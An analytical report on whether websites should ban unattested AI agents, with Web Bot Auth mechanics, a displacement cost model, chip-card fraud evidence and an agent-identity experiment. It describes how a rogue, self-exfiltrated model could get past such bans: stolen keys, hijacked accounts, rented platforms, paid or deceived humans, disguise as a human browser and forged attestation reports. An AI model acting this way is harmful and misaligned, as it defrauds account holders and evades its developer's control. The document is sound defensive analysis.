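# Rogue AI acting through stolen, rented or borrowed credentials: what banning unattested agents gains and costs

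## What attestation proves, and four ways around a ban on unattested agents

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, placing orders and calling other software. People now send agents to websites, and businesses often cannot tell who is behind them. Some turn agents away. Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent made by Meta, in September 2026, and in October JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from reaching customer accounts directly, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). A narrower rule would admit agents that can prove who runs them and refuse the rest.

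Suppose an online shop adopts that narrower rule. An AI model that has escaped its developer's control tries to order something there, and no operator will vouch for it. It signs in with the email address and password of one of the shop's customers, so it looks to the shop like a customer of several years, with a saved card and a delivery address. Whether the rule makes the shop more secure depends on how easily such a model can get a login like this one, and any gain has to be weighed against the loss of the harmless agents that the shop now refuses. AI models have already worked through other people's accounts, for instance in the July 2026 intrusion at the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

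The AI model in this scene is rogue, meaning that it acts outside the control of its developer or operator. A model can go rogue through self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to computers its developer does not control. It can also go rogue while still running on its developer's servers, in an environment that holds all the developer's credentials.

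An attested agent is an automated client that proves, usually with a cryptographic signature, which operator or platform is responsible for it. An unattested agent offers no such proof. It may be malicious, or it may be a researcher's experiment or the weekend project of a small developer who hasn't bothered with keys. Default-deny, or "the ban", is the rule that refuses every agent except those that are attested and accepted. An attested channel is any route that a service already trusts, such as a valid key, a logged-in account, a recognised platform or a verified human. Laundering is sending activity through an attested channel so that it seems to come from the channel's rightful holder. Displacement is the share of blocked activity that moves to another route instead of stopping, and if it is near total, the ban achieves almost nothing.

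### A Web Bot Auth request, step by step

The leading candidate for the proof is Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard by which automated clients sign their web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's core technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for a great many websites, and Major at Google. Few agents sign consistently yet: Google signs only some requests from its own agent, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports, and Meta began signing a small number of Muse's around 12 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Where both sides do take part, a request goes like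 this:

1. The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, typically at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of its request. At a minimum these are the name of the site it is visiting (or the full address of the page) and the address of the key directory. It attaches the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.
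3. The site, or a company that screens traffic for it, fetches the directory unless it already holds a fresh copy. It picks out the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature and the expiry time. The request comes out as verified, invalid, or unverified, the last of these when (for example) the directory is unreachable.
4. The site applies its own policy. Customers of Akamai, another traffic-screening company, can allow verified traffic through or challenge, delay or block it, according to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*.

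The ban belongs entirely to step 4. The protocol does not call for it, and Meunier and Major explicitly deny it support. They write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, and their document gives the site no grounds to treat that request differently.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the stated address signed the covered parts of the message. According to Meunier and Major, it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. It also does not show which model produced the request, which customer gave the order, or what either was trying to achieve. An agent can abandon one address and set up another at any time. The protocol is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them across visits.

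So a rogue model with a cheap domain name could, in principle, publish a key and sign its requests correctly. The ban would keep it out only by requiring an "accepted" identity, which means somebody has to keep a list of accepted identities. Cloudflare keeps one, and its *Verified bots* documentation says a bot must identify itself reliably and must not abuse its access, for instance by ignoring a site's crawling rules. The directory has more than 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. Default-deny therefore depends on vetting at least as much as on cryptography, and a rogue model that expects to fail the vetting has good reason to borrow an identity that has passed.

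The draft has some weaknesses that bear on borrowed credentials. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who captures it can reuse it for any page and any content sent to that site until it expires. Agents can close most of this gap by signing more of the request, but the draft does not require this. There is also no way to revoke a key. An operator that discovers a theft can delete the key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting the key until its saved copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. A site must also store every key with the address it came from. Otherwise, it can attribute a request to an operator that never sent it, and that operator cannot notice the error.

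### One platform's signature, many customers

Signing is simplest when one company runs one bot for one purpose, as with a search engine's crawler. It is more complicated for agent platforms, which are companies that run agents or remote browsers for many customers, often under one shared identity. A remote browser runs on the platform's own machines, and customers control it remotely.

In August 2025 Cloudflare created a category for these platforms, "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* gives the criteria: an end user generally directs the agent, the platform that supplies the browser or infrastructure signs the requests, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the remote-browser companies Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare has since folded the category into its verified bots. It now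 labels a service that a wide range of people can operate "Intermediary", and a bot that only its own operator can send out "Direct". Cloudflare calls the Intermediary arrangement transitive trust, meaning that a site may trust the platform without trusting every customer who uses it.

Biometric Update retells an example from Cloudflare in which Ezra, a personal assistant, runs errands for four clients. Her bank notices that one of the four is guessing passwords, but it cannot tell which one. It can only ban Ezra, so the other three clients lose their access too.

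Finer-grained signing helps up to a point. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) explains that Amazon started with one signing key for the whole browser service of AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents, and plans to give each business customer its own key. Sites could then tell one AgentCore customer from another, but not the individual users behind each customer. Meunier and Major also describe a request with two signatures, one from a user's agent and one from the remote browser it works through. This shows that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

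The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group includes AI agents that act on behalf of end users, but it puts authenticating those users out of scope, along with tracking bots' reputations and defining a vocabulary for their intentions. There is a decent case for leaving out user authentication, because a key tied to one person can also be used to track that person across the web. Meunier and Major advise against such keys for that reason. But without user authentication, a site that adopts the standard in full still doesn't know whom an agent is acting for.

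### Operator, software, person

An attestation can be about the operator who runs an agent, the software or model that is running, or the person the agent acts for. Debates about "verified agents" tend to conflate the three. Web Bot Auth deals with the operator.

The most mature technique for attesting software is workload attestation. Before issuing a short-lived credential to a running program, an identity service checks which machine the program is on, which account launched it and which packaged image it came from. A rogue process on the same machine therefore cannot get another program's credential just by asking for it. However, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that such checks authenticate the "container" and not the "content". The checks establish that the process is trusted, but not what it will do next.

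Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal for verifying the model itself. It puts a hash of the model's parameters (a short code computed from them) into the model's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would be useful against a tampered model but looks much weaker against self-exfiltration, because a stolen copy has the same weights as the approved model and so the same model-level identity. To tell the copy from the original, a site would need proof of where it is running, and Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a running instance without tying it to particular hardware. Even that check would not detect a model that goes rogue inside its approved deployment, since it runs on the right hardware in the right container.

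Attesting the person means showing that a particular human or organisation delegated a particular task. The usual method is an access token that names the user and the agent separately, so a log can record both. This works reasonably well for one step of delegation. But when an agent hands part of the job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service involved trace the delegation back to the human, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

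Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the proof-of-personhood credential World ID, took up the missing person in November 2026. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents the difficulty as one of intermediaries that strip the user from view. The proposal, as Biometric Update describes it, would let sites demand one of four levels of user identification according to risk:

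- nothing about the user, so that the site can judge only the agent;
- a marker that ties together the requests of one session;
- a stable account identifier that lasts across sessions;
- a unique identifier that follows the person everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID.

It is a framework with a working group still forming, and the partners have given no timelines.

Even a site with good evidence on all three counts would have to guess at an agent's intent. An agent with valid credentials can depart from its mandate right after a check, perhaps because a malicious web page has given it new instructions. Cloudflare has made the broader point that sites have wanted bots and unwanted humans, and that knowing whether a visitor is a bot or a human doesn't show whether it means harm.

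### The four routes

A rogue model that a site will not accept can still act through someone it has accepted. For each method, it matters whose identity the site receives and who could notice, because those people would have to catch what the ban lets through.

**Stolen API keys.** An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to a service much as a person types a password. It is normally a bearer credential: it works for whoever holds it, with no check that the holder is the rightful owner. The service attributes the activity to the customer to whom it issued the key. Web Bot Auth is of no direct help here, because the working group's charter excludes programming interfaces and covers only sites meant for human readers. A service that wanted to close this route would have to change the keys themselves, for example by adopting proof of possession, in which every use requires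 a fresh signature from a private key that never travels with the request. A copied token is then worthless on its own. (The private key can still be stolen, and a rogue model that is itself the customer's own agent may hold it quite legitimately.)

The rightful owner might notice an odd bill, and the service might notice odd behaviour. IDM's *Every AI Request Gets a Name Attached* describes a Cloudflare tool that compares each account with its own history, on the reasoning that a sudden departure from normal use is often the first visible sign of a compromised credential. A $50 session from an agent that normally spends $5 would stand out, while a $500 jump by a heavy user might be routine. The tool doesn't block anyone and leaves the decision to an administrator. An intruder that stayed within the owner's habits would presumably escape detection. Shared keys add to the problem because nobody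 can tell which of the programs using a key is misbehaving. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

**Compromised user accounts.** This is the route in the shop scene. The site receives the customer's identity, and the customer is the person most likely to notice, usually after the damage is done. Biometric Update's *Indicio* recounts a hypothetical case from a webinar by Indicio, an identity company. Sarah gives her household assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account to watch fares, and one night it redeems 120,000 of her miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or an intruder may have hijacked the account. The airline can confirm only that somebody spent the miles.

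Arrangements like Sarah's are becoming common, which makes detection harder. Many legitimate agents collect the customer's password and one-time code and sign in as the customer. Help Net Security notes that the login then looks like an ordinary human one, and nothing in the session records that an agent took part. The more customers do this, the less a site's operator can infer from signs of automation on an account, since the customer may well have authorized the software.

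**Rented platform access.** A rogue model, or somebody acting for it, can open an account with an agent platform and send requests through the platform's browsers. Those requests carry a genuine signature, so the model doesn't have to steal anything. Browserbase compares its signed identity to a passport that an agent presents on arrival and the site checks before letting the agent through. The comparison is not exact, because the signed identity names the platform rather than the agent presenting it.

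The platform is best placed to notice abuse, because it knows who pays and can inspect what each customer's sessions do across many sites, while a single site sees only the activity on its own pages. A site that spots abuse must, like Ezra's bank, either tolerate it or ban the whole platform. Cloudflare plans to ease that choice by granting verified status only to operators that show they act against users whom sites report, much as email providers act on spam reports. Until it does, the ban will block this route only about as well as the weakest sign-up check among the accepted platforms.

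**Human intermediaries.** A model can pay or deceive a person into doing what the site will not let it do. That person opens the account, passes the identity check with real documents and places the order, so every check the site runs returns a correct answer. Stronger attestation of the person does not obviously help. World ID would correctly certify that a unique human is present, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from bots, shows only that a human was there at one moment. The intermediary is best placed to notice the problem, but one who knowingly takes the money has little reason to report it, and one who doesn't know about the arrangement may have no reason for suspicion until the consequences arrive. An employment or payment service that connected the two might also have some evidence of the arrangement.

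### Agents that pass for people

All four routes assume that the site asks the visitor for some kind of credential, but on the open web it may not. A shop that wants human customers cannot refuse every unsigned request, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. It can refuse only unsigned visitors it has recognised as agents, and the working group's charter does not cover techniques for telling non-participating bots from other clients. The ban therefore depends on a separate detector, and it won't be applied to an agent that the detector classifies as human.

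Some well-known commercial products already fall into this gap. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, warns that while some cloud-based agents sign their traffic, others work inside the user's own browser, phone or app session and may be indistinguishable from the customer. According to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026), Amazon's core complaint in its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is that Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet, identifies itself as a standard Chrome browser. A rogue model could present itself in the same way, though neither case involves one.

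A strict ban might enlarge this hidden population. Bryan Becker, the Cloudflare product director who presented the November proposal, argued that if sites do not give rule-abiding agents more access, an agent that ignores the rules will come along and users will choose it.

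## A simple model of what the ban gains and costs

A ban that leaves four routes open can still be worth having, and the model below helps show when. Its figures are made up, and nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI agents, so the dollar results matter less than which inputs raise or lower them.

### The gain

The model covers one site over one year. Let N be the number of rogue attempts that would arrive unattested if the site had no ban, and h the average harm from a successful attempt. The site's other defences, such as rate limits and fraud checks, already stop a share b of these attempts. Without the ban, the harm from these attempts is N × h × (1 − b).

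With the ban in place, the site refuses all N attempts at the door. Some of the rogue models behind them give up. The rest, a share q, move to an attested channel and try again, so q measures displacement. Somebody (the site, the agent platform, the owner of a hijacked account) stops a share d of these. The remaining harm is N × h × q × (1 − d), and the gain is the difference between the two amounts:

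Gain = N × h × [(1 − b) − q(1 − d)]

N excludes attempts that would have come through an attested channel even without the ban. The ban does nothing about a rogue model that uses a customer's account from the start, so if most rogue models do this, N and the gain are both small.

### The exclusion cost

On the other side are the harmless agents. Let M be the number of legitimate unattested visits in the same year, e the share of them whose operators cannot become attested, and v the value lost with each refused visit:

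Exclusion cost = M × e × v

If the user can do the same errand by hand, v is only the extra trouble of doing so. Otherwise, v is the full value of the visit. The formula assumes attestation is free for everyone who can get it, so it slightly understates the ban's cost.

### Two cases

The two cases below have the same site, rogue attempts and excluded visitors. They differ in how many rogue models find an attested channel and how well those channels are monitored.

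| | Attested channels watched well | Attested channels watched poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue attempts (N) | 600 | 600 |
| Harm per success (h) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Share already stopped (b) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share displaced (q) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Share stopped there (d) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Successes without the ban | 420 | 420 |
| Successes with the ban | 240 | 427.5 |
| Gain | $1.8 million | −$75,000 |
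| Exclusion cost (M = 2 million, e = 0.40, v = $1) | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Net result | +$1.0 million | −$0.875 million |

Most of the difference comes from d. If q stays at 0.80 and d drops to 0.25, the gain falls from $1.8 million to $0.6 million, which no longer covers the exclusion cost. If d stays at 0.50 and q rises to 0.95, the gain is still $1.35 million. So a site that wants the ban to gain more than it costs should probably focus more on what happens to rogue models after they find another way in than on how many do.

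Suppose every blocked model moves to an attested channel, so that q = 1. The gain is then N × h × (d − b). With d at 0.50, this comes to $1.2 million, or $0.4 million after the exclusion cost. So a ban can still bring a gain when attackers respond by stealing logins, although people often object that this makes it pointless. The gain depends on the site and its partners being better at catching a misused login than they were at catching an anonymous bot. That seems possible, since a login has an owner and a history.

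The ban can also do net harm. With d at 0.25, attested channels stop less than the old defences did, and the harm outweighs the benefit once q passes about 0.93, even without counting the excluded visitors. This could happen if a site stops scrutinising traffic because it is attested, for instance by letting signed requests skip the checks that unsigned ones have to pass. Signed phone calls provide some evidence on whether trusted traffic really does get less scrutiny.

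With well-watched channels, the ban breaks even when v, the value of a refused visit, is $2.25. A price-comparison bot's visit may be worth a few cents, while a visit by an agent renewing a disabled person's prescription may be worth far more than $2.25, so the average could hide large differences. Much of the loss from refused visits also falls on the agents' users, so a shop that counts only its own gains and losses may adopt a ban that costs other people more than it saves the shop.

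### When the site cannot tell who is an agent

The arithmetic so far assumes that the site recognises every agent, which it won't. Let r be the share of rogue agents that the detector recognises, and s the share of legitimate unattested agents that it recognises. A rogue agent that passes for a human gets in as before and meets the same old defences, so the ban changes nothing for it. The gain shrinks to r times its former size and the exclusion cost to s times:

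Net result = r × gain − s × exclusion cost

Honest agents have little reason to hide and rogue ones have plenty, so one would expect r to be smaller than s, and the gain then shrinks faster than the cost. Suppose that the detector recognises 90% of honest agents and 30% of rogue ones. With well-watched attested channels, the gain drops to $540,000 and the exclusion cost only to $720,000, so the site that was $1 million ahead is now $180,000 behind. To break even it would need to recognise rogue agents at least 44% as often as honest ones. (Experimenters have begun to measure recognition rates.)

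If the ban drives more rogue agents into disguise, r falls further, and disguise becomes another form of displacement. Agents that disguise themselves successfully face the site's ordinary defences again, so the share of them stopped returns to about b.

### Why blocked attackers often do not move

The displacement figures of 0.80 and 0.95 are guesses, and they look high given the evidence on profit-seeking criminals. Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet fewer than 5% a year have an account hijacked. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because an attack on a large population must be profitable on average, however well it works on particular people.

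They calculate the attacker's expected profit by multiplying each user's probability of falling for the attack by what the attacker would get from that user, and adding this up over everyone attacked. They then multiply the sum by the probability that the service provider does not step in, and subtract the cost of the attack. Nobody bothers with an attack that loses money, even if it works perfectly on some people. It can lose money because too few people fall for it, the average account contains too little, other attackers have already emptied the accounts, or the provider's fraud checks catch nearly everything.

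Attackers may also pass up a profitable attack because a better one exists. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a flaw researchers found in chip-and-PIN, the system in which a shopper inserts a chip card and types a code. Criminals had little use for the flaw because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked this protection and were just as valuable.

This suggests that q could be well below 1 for the ban, since laundering has to be profitable after the attacker has bought or stolen a credential. But the card example also implies that an attacker turned away by one shop may go to another that has no ban. That is a success for the first shop, whose own q really is lower, but the web as a whole gains nothing. A q measured at one site will therefore understate displacement across the web.

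Criminologists have looked for the same effect in situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make a particular crime harder in a particular setting. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects and found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, it found the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell outside the project's target. Where displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the gain, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

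The 26% can't be used as q in the formula, because it measures how often evaluators saw any displacement, and q is how much of the activity moves. The analogy is also loose, because software can try another login in seconds, while a burglar has to travel to another neighbourhood. Still, the review is decent evidence against assuming that displacement is always near total.

CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes a finding closer to laundering. In a study of the port of Rotterdam, the perpetrators changed after the port tightened its security. Port workers, whom the port already trusted, became involved in cocaine trafficking, and some supplied information or access cards. This is only one study, but it fits the worry that stricter access controls make insiders more valuable.

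### What happened after chip cards

The switch to chip payment cards is the nearest thing to a trial of the ban. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe and shop with the copy. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copy nearly useless at a chip terminal. But the chip doesn't protect online purchases, where the buyer types in the card number.

In Britain the copying largely stopped. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that losses from counterfeit cards fell to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017 (EMV is the technical standard for chip cards). Total card fraud, however, rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017. By 2025, counterfeit card losses were down to £4.7 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. Purchases with stolen card details, mostly online, accounted for £423.5 million that year, or 71%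 of all card fraud.

Some of this apparent displacement is just growth in card use. King attributes the rise in online fraud partly to criminals who switched to it and partly to the rapid growth of online shopping. Fraud per £100 spent hardly changed over those seven years, going from 7.4 pence to 7.0 pence. The fall in counterfeiting after 2010 was only about an eighth as large as the rise in total fraud, so it cannot account for much of that rise, although most of the switch to chips was over by then and criminals who had moved earlier may have kept expanding. Losses on lost and stolen cards more than doubled between 2010 and 2016, which surprised King because the PIN was supposed to prevent them. A genuine card is worth more to a thief when copies no longer work, and a ban would probably make genuine credentials more valuable to thieves in a similar way.

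Other countries had different experiences:

- **France.** Online fraud drove total card fraud up after 2010, then fell sharply in 2016 and 2017. By then 98% of cardholders had some form of strong authentication, such as an extra code, and 73% of merchants supported a protocol for using it online.
- **Australia.** Online fraud jumped in 2014, just after card networks began making shops or banks without chip technology pay for counterfeit fraud. Counterfeiting rose for a while too, because cash machines got chip readers two or three years later than shops did, and criminals went on using copied cards there.
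- **United States.** Fumiko Hayashi, in a 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, found no surge in online debit-card fraud after chips arrived in 2015. On the large networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate had risen by more than two basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the two years before, and it rose by less than that in the two years after.

King had expected the United States to follow Britain, and in the first year it seemed to, as the in-person fraud rate across all types of card fell and the remote rate rose. Hayashi, whose data cover only debit cards but run to 2021, suggests two reasons why the surge did not come. American merchants and banks already had fairly advanced tools against online fraud by 2015, and criminals had little reason to move online because counterfeit cards still worked. Her companion briefing for the Kansas City Fed puts the counterfeit rate on the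 large networks at 9.0 basis points in 2015 and 9.1 in 2021. Terminals could still fall back on the magnetic stripe. The absence of displacement in America is therefore not very reassuring, since it partly reflects a failure to block counterfeiting.

France is the better precedent for a ban. Its online fraud fell when banks and shops strengthened the channel criminals were using, which corresponds to raising d in the model. A site could likewise strengthen its attested channels before it bans unattested agents.

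Strong authentication has since had a displacement problem too. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank report that it still works against the fraud it was meant to stop, but criminals increasingly manipulate people into making the payments themselves. A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) notes that card losses are also significantly higher on transactions outside the European Economic Area, where the rules do not require strong authentication.

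The model assumes that an attempt does the same harm, h, whichever way it comes in, but British fraud data give some reason to doubt this. In 2025 the average loss was about £2,300 in cases where the customer was tricked into paying and about £184 in unauthorised cases, calculated from UK Finance totals. These are different crimes, so the gap does not measure the effect of displacement. But if laundered attempts did 75% more harm than unattested ones, the ban's $1.8 million gain would vanish, even if attested channels were well monitored.

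Harm per case can fall too. One-time passcodes have reduced the average loss from stolen card details, which fell from £300 in 2015 to £132 in 2025, although criminals often trick people into giving up the codes. But cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, so total losses barely changed. Limiting what each account can lose is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who can try again with almost no effort or expense.

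### An attacker with little labour cost and other aims

Florêncio and Herley's threat model excludes persistent, well-resourced attackers and those with non-monetary motives. A capable rogue model might be such an attacker, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to it.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, reduces the criminal's constraint to the condition that the expected gain must exceed the cost. He adds that this constrains nobody if the cost is zero or the gain is unlimited, but he thought neither was realistic, and he called cost the main limit on attackers' effort. Much of that cost was human labour. An attacker could cheaply send the same email to millions of people, but studying each of them would have taken too much work.

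AI is weakening this constraint. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) both say a shortage of skilled labour has limited cyberattacks, and expect AI to ease it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords. The models found over 600, about twice as many as a conventional tool, and made fewer mistakes. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, and the extra expense was worthwhile if each password was worth more than 40 cents. Those models are long out of date, and prices for a given level of ability had already fallen steeply.

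Cheap labour also lets a rogue model retry more often, so the shares b and d have to describe the outcome after all its tries. Suppose attested channels stop half of all single tries and the tries are independent. A model with three stolen keys then gets through seven times out of eight. If b stays at 0.30 and q at 0.80, the gain is exactly zero. If the model could retry just as freely without the ban, b would fall as well and some of the gain would come back. How freely it can retry depends on the supply of credentials.

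A rogue model may not need money, which weakens a second brake on credential theft, the difficulty of turning access into cash. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so criminals need "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and pass them on in a form the bank cannot claw back. Herley considers recruiting mules the real limit on the business of stealing bank passwords. Attackers without financial aims have often achieved their goal as soon as they gain access. The same would apply to a rogue model seeking computing power, a private document or a place to store a copy of itself.

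This matters for d. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance. But a bank can block or reverse a payment after a thief has logged in, whereas nobody can undo the reading of a document, so a d of 0.70 looks too optimistic for trusted channels when the harm is of that second kind.

However, a rogue model still needs computing power, and it may have more to lose from discovery than a criminal does. A fraudster whose stolen account stops working can buy another, while a model that is noticed might be shut down for good. The model could therefore avoid risky logins, which would lower q. It is hard to say how much weight to give this, because it depends on the model's aims and on how well it judges its own chances.

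*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) handles a similar uncertainty by considering three kinds of attacker: one who wants profit and picks soft targets, a state that hardly cares about cost, and one who wants disruption. It judges the risk to the financial system by the worst of these, since rare and severe attacks are what threaten stability. The same approach seems sensible here when the harm could be very large. For ordinary fraud, criminals' past behaviour is a fair guide and q may be modest. For a persistent model it is safer to set q close to 1. The ban is then worth having only if attested channels stop enough more than the old defences did, which with the figures above means a d of at least 0.43.

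### Delay, money and traces

The formula counts only whether an attempt succeeds, but a ban can also help by delaying success. Suppose a rogue model needs ten days to get an acceptable credential, and its developer has a 5% chance each day of noticing and shutting it down. The developer then has about a 40% chance of stopping it before it reaches the site. This would lower q in the formula. The ban doesn't delay a model that already has a working key.

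Laundering may also cost the model money, for instance for a platform subscription, a stolen account or a person's fee, and this can use up a small budget. But if the money goes to a thief, it finances more theft, and other people's accounts become more attractive targets than before the ban.

Finally, using someone else's credentials leaves evidence. Platforms keep payment records, services keep login histories, and investigators can question any human intermediary. An anonymous bot leaves much less evidence, so even when a rogue AI succeeds using someone else's credentials, the records may help investigators find the model and prevent the next attempt. However, the records will lead first to the credential's rightful holder, and investigators will have to trace the activity back from there. The holder may be locked out or under suspicion in the meantime.

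## Controlled experiments on agent identity checks

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, report what is probably the closest thing to a laboratory trial of default-deny. They simulated a federation of eight organisations, each with five AI agents running the offices of a university. Four of the agents handled admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, and the fifth dealt with other organisations. Requests went through a checkpoint that ran as ordinary code outside the models, so a persuasive message could not change its decision.

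### Adding checks one at a time

Nguyen and Husain began with no checks and then switched on four kinds in turn:

- **Identity.** The request must carry a signature made with the sender's private key.
- **Trust.** The sender's certificate must come from an authority that the federation recognises, and it must be neither expired nor revoked.
- **Attestation.** The agent that is about to act must be running its approved model, tools and standing instructions.
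- **Policy.** Rules limit what a request can do. Another organisation may read records, for example, but may not change them.

They tried 14 attacks, each in five wordings on five agent models, and repeated every combination three times, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five other model instances judged whether each attack had been stopped. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 49%, 61%, 76% and finally 84%.

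| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all four |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% |
| "Stolen certificate" | 53% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Certificate issued by the wrong organisation | 75% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% |
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Tool replaced with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| Agent's standing instructions altered | 27% | 100% |
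| Old transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% |
| Outside organisation orders a change to records | 15% | 71% |
| Compromised agent | 44% | 67% |
| Malicious insider | 96% | 81% |
| Hidden instructions in a document | 51% | 52% |
| Collusion | 31% | 32% |

The 84% is an average over the attacks that Nguyen and Husain chose to include, so a different selection would have given a different figure. The breakdown by type of attack is more informative. In the first eight rows, something is wrong with a credential or with the software, and the checks raise the average share of attacks stopped from 43% to 100%. In the last six rows, everyone's credentials and software are in order, and the identity, trust and attestation checks together raise the average only from 42% to 43%.

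The policy rules then raised it to 63%, and nearly all of the increase came from two attacks, the repeated transaction and the outside order to change records. A rule against the action stopped most of these attempts regardless of who made them. It missed some because it applies only when the agent makes the exact call the rule covers.

The checks showed no gain above noise against compromised agents, malicious insiders or collusion. Nguyen and Husain put the noise at 10 to 25 percentage points because results moved by that much even for attacks that no check was meant to stop. Collusion is especially hard to block because a request that combines private data from two offices looks the same whether or not it is legitimate. The system lets such requests through and logs them for review.

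A rogue model using somebody else's credentials belongs with the last six attacks. Proof of identity did next to nothing against those, but limits on what an authenticated caller may do stopped a good share of two of them. This suggests that a site should try to raise d in the gain formula more through rules about actions than through better identification.

Some of the perfect scores are also less impressive than they look. The code is written to refuse every request without a key, so its 100% refusal rate on those requests confirms only that it works. The swapped model's 0% baseline has a similar explanation, since the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job and left nothing for any model to refuse.

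Harmless tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks added only about 174 microseconds per request. But the agents doing these tasks must have held valid credentials, or the checks would have blocked them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about what is lost by excluding agents that cannot get credentials.

### Stolen certificates and stolen keys

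In the "stolen certificate" attack, which would be better named "forged certificate", the impersonator presents a certificate from an authority that the federation does not recognise. The request passes the identity check because the key behind the certificate is real, but the trust check then rejects it. The attack therefore does not test the use of stolen credentials, which is the case that matters here.

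A thief who copied a genuine certificate but not its private key could not produce a valid signature. Nguyen and Husain argue that the identity check would stop this thief, but say they did not measure it. A thief who also had the private key could send requests that look just like the owner's, and they acknowledge that their system does not detect this. Somebody has to notice the theft, revoke the certificate and issue a new one, and Nguyen and Husain did not measure how long that takes. The study therefore leaves out the theft of a working credential, which is the main way around a ban.

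The compromised partner attack comes closer to a genuine credential in the wrong hands. The trust check stopped it by refusing an organisation that the federation had already revoked, which is easier than stopping one whose compromise is still unknown.

Attestation has a comparable gap, because in the simulation an organisation checks its own agent just before the agent acts, and the whole check runs inside one program. Nguyen and Husain have separately released a software package that is closer to what a website would need. The caller's host sends a signed report of the model, tools and instructions it is running, and the receiving organisation compares this with the approved record. However, the experimental results do not come from that package, and whoever controls the host can falsify the report, so a rogue model that had taken over its own machine could report whatever the receiver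 expected.

The agent models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all far behind the current frontier. That gap hardly matters for attacks that code stops, but it matters a lot for the rest, because their outcome depends on whether the model refuses. Two of the five models never stopped the hidden-instructions attack, and another stopped it 93% of the time.

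The attacks also involved only two of the eight organisations. For three attacks (the expired certificate, the certificate from the wrong organisation and the altered instructions), Nguyen and Husain measured only the baseline and the deciding check, and inferred the other results. Excluding these three, containment still rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also models under test, which is not ideal, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

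### Recognising an agent that does not sign

The simulated checkpoint treats every request as coming from an agent, whereas a website needs a detector to pick the agents out.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site for their paper *FP-Agent* and sent seven browsing agents to it: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent ran 1,000 trials, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

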